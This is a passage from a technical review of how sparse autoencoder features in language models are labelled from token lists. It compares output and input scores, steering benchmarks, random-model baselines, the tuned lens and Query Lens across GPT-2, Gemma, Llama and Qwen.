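For the output score, the researchers run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and find the token in ℓ that the model ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) p

S_out = P(with the feature amplified) − P(without)

The rank makes little difference to the output score. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has a first factor of 0.996. The score is therefore close to the increase in one listed token's probability under strong amplification, and the other 19 tokens could all be junk without affecting it.

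A token list can match what a feature responds to but not what it causes. A layer 8 feature of Gemma 2 2B, whose list contains forms of "primary", fires on that word and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though "primary" had come just before. A layer 22 feature whose list contains forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it by a suitable amount, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. They found that features rarely scored high on both measures, and that high input scores were mostly in early layers and high output scores in later ones.

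The output score can be misleading when both scores are high. A layer 18 feature has "contact" at the top of its list and "lenses" further down. Amplifying it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, which counts as a success because "lenses" is on the list. The feature seems to have acted like the "primary" feature, making the model continue as though it had just read "contact". Unlike the "primary" feature's list, this one happens to include the continuation.

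Arad and colleagues found that selecting features by output score improved steering. They counted how many of a feature's listed tokens appeared in steered texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But this measure and the output score use the same token list, so a feature that steers well towards a topic missing from its list would score poorly on both.

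AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this problem because another language model judges whether the text contains the intended concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. The table shows scores for autoencoder features of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
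| All features, in Arad and colleagues' replication | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report compares their filtered scores with the earlier published ones. The filtered score was 86% higher in layer 20 and 21% higher in layer 31 than in their own unfiltered replication. The benchmark pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept, and the remaining concepts may be easier. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

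The output score can also be too low for features with rare-token lists. Suppose all 20 tokens on a feature's list are under-trained and the model gives each a probability of 10⁻⁹. If amplifying the feature adds 10 to their logits and changes little else, each probability rises only to about 0.00002. The output score is then close to zero, and the filter removes the feature even if it steers well towards a theme that the list doesn't show. The filter probably removes many features with misleading lists, but it cannot separate the sound features among them from the junk.

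A criterion that doesn't depend on the token list would avoid this problem. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks features by how much amplifying them changes the model's distribution over next tokens. In all three models tested, features selected this way steered better than features selected by output score. Selecting features by when they fire also has limits, because the features whose activations correlate most strongly with a behaviour are not always the best for producing it (*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, 2026).

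### High scores without learned computation

People often check a token list against activating text. One common method has a language model predict a feature's activation on each token from its explanation, then correlates the predictions with the real activations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that this method favours broad explanations. For example, a predictor that marks every "stop" can get a high correlation even if the feature fires on "stop" only in some contexts.

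Scores can also be high when the underlying model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a retitled version of the random-transformer study mentioned earlier, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia models. They used the ordinary trained model, the model with its weights from before training, and two versions with weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance. One of these replaced all the weights, and the other kept the trained input and output matrices. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

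Features from each autoencoder, 100 in all cases, were scored by fuzzing, in which a language model reads an explanation and a passage with certain tokens marked, then judges whether those tokens activate the feature. In Pythia 6.9B, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the scores were worse at separating trained from randomised versions in larger models.

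The explanations for random models are not necessarily wrong. A random transformer still receives the same vector each time a word appears, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word, and "fires on this word" is a correct explanation. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ_t a_t log a_t

Here a_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its top passages. A feature that fires on only one token has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = log 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, H rose with depth. It tended to be lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way, so their features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers conclude that high average scores don't by themselves show that an autoencoder has recovered learned computation,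 and they recommend routinely comparing against randomised models.

Their scores use only activating text, but the problem could extend to token lists in models with tied embeddings. In these models, a feature that only records the current word tends to have that word at the top of its token list. The label could therefore agree with the activating text even in a random model, which has learned nothing about when to output the word. This makes agreement between a token list and activating text weaker evidence for a label in GPT-2 or Gemma than in an untied model such as Pythia.

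### What an explainer does with under-trained tokens

No published experiment seems to have measured how an explainer model labels a feature whose token list consists mostly of under-trained tokens. The tests above average over random samples of features and don't separate out such lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do state in their prompt that the list may include unrelated terms, symbols or programming jargon, and they instruct the explainer to find a shared theme and "disregard any noise in the list".

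That instruction makes sense for a list with a clear theme and a few odd entries. It could produce a wrong label when the odd entries are themselves the theme, as with a feature for byte fragments or one that promotes or suppresses rare tokens as a class. The prompt also asks for a specific sentence, discourages broad answers, and doesn't offer "no theme" as an option. An explainer that dismisses 45 of 50 tokens as noise may therefore name the feature after the other five, which could be on the list by chance.

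An example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggests that explainers can read too much into a token list. For a feature in layer 19 of Gemma, the description generated from the token list mentions self-reflection, purpose, identity and themes in literature or philosophy, while the description generated from logit changes mentions the term "general" and its context. If the token list also consisted mainly of forms of "general", the explainer inferred those philosophical themes from a single word.

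Longer lists don't solve the problem. In the invented vocabulary used earlier, about one in forty random directions would still give a list of 50 tokens that are almost all rare.

An experimenter could take features whose labels pass both tests, replace 10, 25 and then 40 of each feature's top 50 tokens with under-trained ones, ask the explainer for a new label each time, and repeat the tests. Lists from random directions would show how often the explainer finds a theme where none exists. Running the experiment with and without activating text would show whether the text keeps labels accurate when the list is bad. In the GPT-2 results, adding token lists to activating text improved the average score on both tests, which is mildly encouraging, but an average could hide harm to the features with the worst lists.

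*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automated agent that starts from activating text, treats the vocabulary projection only as a first guess about the output, and requires evidence from interventions before accepting a description. In its evaluation, the paper calls the projection "not stable enough to serve as the output ground truth", partly because it can reflect what made the feature fire. Rare tokens can still appear in lists made from interventions, because amplifying a feature can also move the logits of all under-trained tokens together. Sorting tokens by change in probability instead of change in logit would mostly avoid this at normal activation strengths.

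## Layer depth and indirect effects

A token list describes a feature's effect on the output only if the later layers pass its decoder direction through unchanged. Several of the strangest lists for GPT-2 come from layer 2. Ten of the model's twelve layers run after that point, and any of them may add to a feature's effect or cancel it.

### One route among many

Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through an attention block and then through a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions, while the feed-forward block works on one position at a time. If a feature changes the stream by a small vector δ, the next block's output changes by about Jδ, where J is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. The change in the stream after the block is therefore about (I + J)δ, where I is the identity matrix.

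Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, multiply these factors to get a feature's whole effect on the logits. If n blocks follow the feature, and one ignores the final normalisation, then

∂(logits)/∂z_i = U (I + J_n) ⋯ (I + J_2)(I + J_1) d_i

where U is the output matrix with one row per token. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route that the change can take through the blocks. The route that bypasses every block gives U d_i, which is the ordinary token list. All the other terms together are the indirect effect. A layer 8 feature in GPT-2 small has eight blocks after it and 256 routes, and the token list covers one of them. A layer 2 feature has twenty blocks after it and more than a million routes.

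The number of routes matters less than the size of their effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each block adds a response 0.3 times as long as the change that reaches it, always at right angles to that change. The original direction then accounts for half of the change's squared length after eight blocks and 18% after twenty. A block can also cancel what the feature wrote, so the token list shows an effect that never reaches the output. Attention can also carry a feature's effect to later positions, which a list for the next token leaves out.

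The term U d_i is the same for every text, but the Jacobians vary with the model's state. A feature's direct effect per unit of activation is therefore constant, up to the divisor in the final normalisation, while its indirect effect changes from passage to passage.

Zhang and colleagues say the main limitation of vocabulary projection is that it assumes intermediate states share the output vocabulary's vector space. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, by Nora Belrose and colleagues, gives some idea of how far this assumption fails. In Pythia 12B, the covariance of the hidden states differed more between layers that were further apart, and it often changed sharply at the last layer. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens consistently gave some tokens too much probability. Its predictions, averaged over text, diverged from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most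 layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes diverged by 0.0068 bits.

These measurements are for whole hidden states. But a decoder direction from an early layer is in the same space as that layer's hidden states, so projecting it through the output matrix may give misleading tokens for the same reason.

### Coherent lists by depth

Liu and Deng measured how the share of features with coherent token lists changes from layer to layer. They computed two lists for each feature. One multiplies the decoder direction by the output matrix, after the final normalisation, and shows which tokens the feature should promote. The other multiplies the encoder direction by the input matrix and shows which tokens should activate the feature. A feature passes if its list meets three criteria:

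- *Spelling.* For each pair among the top ten tokens, take the Levenshtein distance (the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other), divide it by the length of the longer token and subtract the result from 1. The average over all pairs must be high.
- *Cosine.* The average cosine between the embeddings of the top ten tokens must be high.
- *Entropy.* Apply a softmax to the 100 highest scores. The entropy of the result must be low, which means that a few tokens stand out.

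The cutoff for each criterion is the median over all features in one calibration layer, which for the decoder lists is about two thirds of the way through the model. Liu and Deng applied the same cutoffs to every other layer.

| Model | Embeddings | Decoder lists that pass, mean | Decoder lists over depth | Encoder lists that pass, mean | Encoder lists over depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | tied | 24.01% | U-shaped | 24.66% | U-shaped |
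| Gemma 2 9B | tied | 25.62% | U-shaped | 25.16% | U-shaped |
| Llama 3.1 8B | untied | 20.8% | from near zero to over 50% | 8.9% | very high at first, negligible after the first third |

The effect of distance is clearest in Llama. Its early features have readable lists on the input side and almost none on the output side, and its late features have the reverse. Around layer 11 of 32, the pass rate for coherent lists is below 1% on both sides.

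Many of Gemma's earliest features have coherent output lists, which seems to contradict this. Gemma's tied embeddings probably explain the difference, because they tend to put the current token on a feature's output list even if the feature doesn't promote that token. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature's encoder and decoder directions also have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the token lists computed from them largely repeat each other. A readable list from an early Gemma layer is therefore poor evidence that later layers don't transform the feature.

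### What the three criteria accept and reject

The pass rates depend on where Liu and Deng set the cutoffs. They set each cutoff at the median for the calibration layer, so half of that layer's features pass each criterion. If the criteria were independent, 12.5% of the layer's features would pass all three, and if the same features passed every criterion, 50% would. The mean pass rate for Gemma 2 9B's decoder lists was 25.6% with the median cutoffs, 50.5% with looser quartile cutoffs and 10.0% with stricter ones. The pattern over depth hardly changed (the rank correlation with the original was at least 0.95 for decoder lists in all three models), so the evidence for that pattern is much stronger than the evidence for the pass rates themselves.

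The entropy cutoffs also mean different things in different models. A choice among e^H equally likely tokens has entropy H. The cutoff is 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B's decoder lists, equivalent to about 1.7 tokens, and 2.91 for Llama's, equivalent to about 18. For Gemma's encoder lists it is 4.60496, just below the maximum of log 100, or 4.60517. The encoder scores are small because nothing rescales them, so the softmax is almost flat. A layer with longer encoder vectors would have lower entropies even if its lists were no better.

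The spelling criterion favours different forms of one word. The average similarity is 0.64 for "pull", "pulls", "pulled" and "pulling", but only 0.16 for "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow", which is below the cutoff of 0.195 for Gemma 2 9B. The GPT-2 layer 7 feature for continuation bytes would score zero because its ten tokens are different single characters, even though the list probably describes the feature correctly.

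Under-trained tokens can pass the cosine criterion. Some would also pass because their spellings are similar. For example, " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" have a similarity of 0.79. The entropy criterion is better at excluding under-trained tokens. If the shared rare-token direction raises the scores of a hundred tokens together, their scores are nearly equal and their entropy is close to the maximum, so the list should fail. A list in which one under-trained token scores far above the others could still pass.

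As a check on the criteria, Liu and Deng had Llama 3 70B judge whether the top five tokens of a list express one coherent meaning. For each of eight layers per model and type of list, the judge saw 1,000 features that passed all three criteria and 1,000 that failed all three. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The mean was 0.83. This is high, but the sample left out every feature that passed one or two criteria, which are the hard cases. The judge also saw only tokens, so its agreement confirms that the lists look coherent and not that they describe the features.

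The judge called 5–11% of the passing decoder lists incoherent. These may include lists of under-trained tokens, since one example of an incoherent list in the judge's instructions contains "StoreMessageInfo" and " protoimpl". If so, the judge would reject such a list even when it correctly describes a feature that affects rare tokens as a class.

### What removal adds

In Liu and Deng's removal experiment, described earlier, the effect also varied with depth. Removing features with coherent lists changed the top token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. In Gemma 2 9B, the median was about 1 in the first 25 layers and rose to 7.1 by layer 40, as one would expect if the direct effect dominates near the output.

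Two details of the design make the gap look larger than it should. Liu and Deng measured both removals at the top token of the feature with the coherent list, and there was no reason to expect the control to affect that token. They also matched the control to the tested feature by the length of the decoder directions but not by activation. The tested feature was at its peak in the text that activates it most strongly, while the control only had to be active at the same position.

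Measuring the change in the whole predicted distribution avoids the first problem. The median KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.016 to 0.38 for features with coherent lists and at most 0.005 for the controls. The features with coherent lists therefore do affect predictions. But Liu and Deng report the absolute change in the logit, so the experiment doesn't establish that each feature *promotes* its top token. In an early layer, removing the record of the current word could raise or lower that word's logit through its effects on later layers.

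### Features that redirect attention

Some features without a coherent token list have a measurable function in the next layer. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position, and copies more information from positions whose keys match the query. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices to see which features would match which. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten best matches received more than 95% of its attention. Query specialists made up 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B, 40% in Gemma 2 2B and 10% in Llama.

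The calculation makes all the features in a layer compete at once, which never happens in real text, so these percentages are hard to interpret. The removal experiments are more convincing. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention by a median KL divergence of 0.010 to 0.246, depending on the layer. The median for controls was never above 0.0017, and the specialist had the larger effect in at least 93% of pairs.

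In most Gemma layers, features whose lists failed the coherence test had higher attention scores on average than features whose lists passed. The two groups overlap a lot, and the pattern reverses in Llama's early layers. Still, a feature that influences where an attention head attends need not point towards any particular output token. Its list may consist of tokens that happen to lie near its direction, so it would be a mistake to call the feature junk because of that list.

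### Vectors that steer without a readable list

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found a similar gap with function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms or past tenses. Each vector was the average activation on 15 prompts with worked examples minus the average on 15 prompts without them. Adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt should make the model do the task. The study covered 12 tasks, each with eight prompt wordings, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

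The vectors often worked well, with 82–98% accuracy on past tenses, depending on the model. Yet when Nadaf multiplied the vectors by the output matrix, even those with over 90% accuracy gave incoherent lists of tokens. Nadaf scored the lists by how many of the top 50 tokens were correct answers. Low scores are unsurprising, because the right answer depends on the word in the prompt, so a vector for "give the antonym" should not favour particular answers. But the lists did not reveal the task either.

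A second test used the logit lens to look for the answers in the model's ordinary activations, without steering. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked more than 10% of the time, but the lens did not put the right answer in its top ten that often at any layer. The reverse occurred in only three combinations. The abstract claims that steering did at least as well as the lens on every task and model, which is hard to reconcile with those three.

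Layer depth may explain this result. Steering worked best when Nadaf added the vector at layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. More than twenty layers had to turn the instruction into an answer, so almost all of the vector's effect was indirect. Unlike autoencoder features, function vectors are differences between averages, which can contain much that is irrelevant to the task. But they do show that a direction can have a strong, predictable effect on a model without a readable token list.

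Autoencoder features may be even less predictable. Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, report that few features have one consistent effect on later computation. Features tied to fixed information, such as a fact about a person, more often have structured effects, though these usually span several directions. Features associated with context-dependent operations mostly have diffuse effects. No single token list, however it is computed, can be right for these features in every passage.

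### The tuned lens

The tuned lens tries to correct for depth by learning a translation from each layer to the last. For layer ℓ, Belrose and colleagues train a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ so that

logits = U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

comes as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model's final prediction. The matrix can rotate and stretch the hidden state h to match the last layer's coordinates, and b_ℓ stands in for the average output of the layers that haven't run yet. The logit lens, by contrast, sets that output to zero. In every Pythia model tested, and in GPT-NeoX-20B, the translated states predicted the next token better than the logit lens did at every depth. The bias towards particular tokens was also much lower.

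Nadaf tried a restricted version of the method on the function-vector results, and it closed only one of 14 gaps between steering and readability. That version can rescale and shift each coordinate but cannot rotate the state, so the result is weak evidence about the full method. A small neural network trained to find the answers succeeded in five of ten cases, which means the information was sometimes present in a form no linear translation would reveal.

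The tuned lens replaces a feature's decoder direction d_i with A_ℓ d_i + b_ℓ before multiplying by the output matrix. Lee and colleagues found that this gave slightly worse descriptions of what features promote than the plain projection in all four models they tested, even though their lenses reduced the divergence from the final prediction by 42–76% when applied to whole hidden states. They attribute the worse descriptions to training, because the lens was trained on hidden states in which many features are active together, and a single decoder direction has a different length and structure.

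The formula suggests two more specific problems. First, the vector b_ℓ is the same for every feature in a layer, so if it is long compared with A_ℓ d_i, all the lists will look alike, much as they do when the bias of the final normalisation dominates a very short vector. Second, the matrix A_ℓ learns correlations, so if a feature usually appears together with another one that causes an effect on the output, the first feature's list can reflect the second's effect.

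### Query Lens

Query Lens calculates the indirect effect from the model itself. The version for outputs uses the full product of Jacobians given earlier, with each Jacobian evaluated on sample text. Lee and colleagues used 1,024 passages of 32 tokens and report that the choice of passages made little difference to the lists. The version for inputs starts from the encoder direction w_i and works backwards through the m blocks before the feature. If x is the current token and e_t is the input vector of token t, the score is

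s_t = w_i · (I + J_m) ⋯ (I + J_1) (e_t − e_x) / ‖e_t − e_x‖

which estimates how much replacing x with t would raise the feature's activation, per unit of distance between the two input vectors. The case for having two lists is strong: *From Input to Output* found that, among 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both sides, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%.

Lee and colleagues sampled 100 features per layer and took the top 25 tokens from each method. The input score, as in Arad and colleagues' work, is the share of a feature's top activating tokens that appear on the list. For the output score, they forced the feature to several strengths after 100 neutral openings, found the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking, and counted how many were on the list. "Forced activation" is the earlier method, which lists the tokens whose logits change most when the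 feature is forced on. It is shown here at its best setting.

| Model | Output: plain projection | Output: tuned lens | Output: forced activation | Output: Query Lens | Input: plain projection | Input: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
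| Qwen 3 1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 8.9% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 21.7% |

The gains on the output side are modest. In GPT-2, Query Lens found 3.8 of the 25 tokens on average, compared with 3.1 for the plain projection. The 95% intervals of the two methods overlap for Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen. Output scores fell with distance from the last layer, and the relative advantage of Query Lens over the plain projection grew, both as expected from the argument about depth.

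The gains on the input side are much larger, but they may not come entirely from the indirect effect. The Query Lens formula measures the difference from the current token and divides by its length, while the plain projection appears to use the raw input vectors. This rescaling alone could improve a list by removing the advantage of long vectors. Running the plain projection with the same rescaling would separate the two causes.

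The output score also has a weakness that matters for rare tokens, because it measures how far a token rises in rank as a share of the vocabulary. In GPT-2, a token that climbs from rank 40,000 to rank 10,000 gains 60 percentage points but remains very improbable, while a token that climbs from rank 500 to first place gains only one. The 25 tokens used as the right answer may therefore be mostly improbable, and a method could score well by listing tokens that the model would almost never write.

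Query Lens lists are also easier to read. GPT-5-nano rated how closely the tokens on each list fit a single theme, from 0 to 10. With Query Lens, the average rating for output lists rose from 4.9 to 6.0 in GPT-2 and from 5.1 to 7.0 in Qwen. The plain list for one layer 0 feature in GPT-2 includes " biologist" and " ecology" alongside " resil", "soDeliveryDate" and a row of angle brackets. Its Query Lens list consists of words such as " forestry", " deforestation" and " zoo". This looks like a sound feature whose plain list was contaminated with unrelated tokens, leaving the two ecological words as the only hint of its theme.

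Lee and colleagues suggest that each later layer responds to a feature through its own small subspace. They fitted low-rank maps from decoder directions in GPT-2 to the responses of later layers, and maps to the same layer overlapped much more than maps to different layers. But they measured overlap between the maps' column spaces, which contain the responses, whereas the part of the feature that a layer uses lies in the row space. The overlap may therefore only show that each layer writes to much the same subspace whatever the input.

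Query Lens isn't designed to remove rare tokens. It changes the vector but still multiplies it by the same output matrix, so the shared rare-token direction can still push under-trained tokens up the list. The forest feature's list improved because the later layers raised the scores of tokens related to its theme above those of the under-trained tokens. The layer 2 features in GPT-2 with "Magikarp" at the bottom of their lists would be a good test. If Query Lens found a theme for them, and random directions of the same length gave no comparable theme, the odd tokens would probably be contamination. If the lists still consisted of under-trained tokens, the features might affect the scores of those tokens as a class, which the split removal proposed earlier could test.
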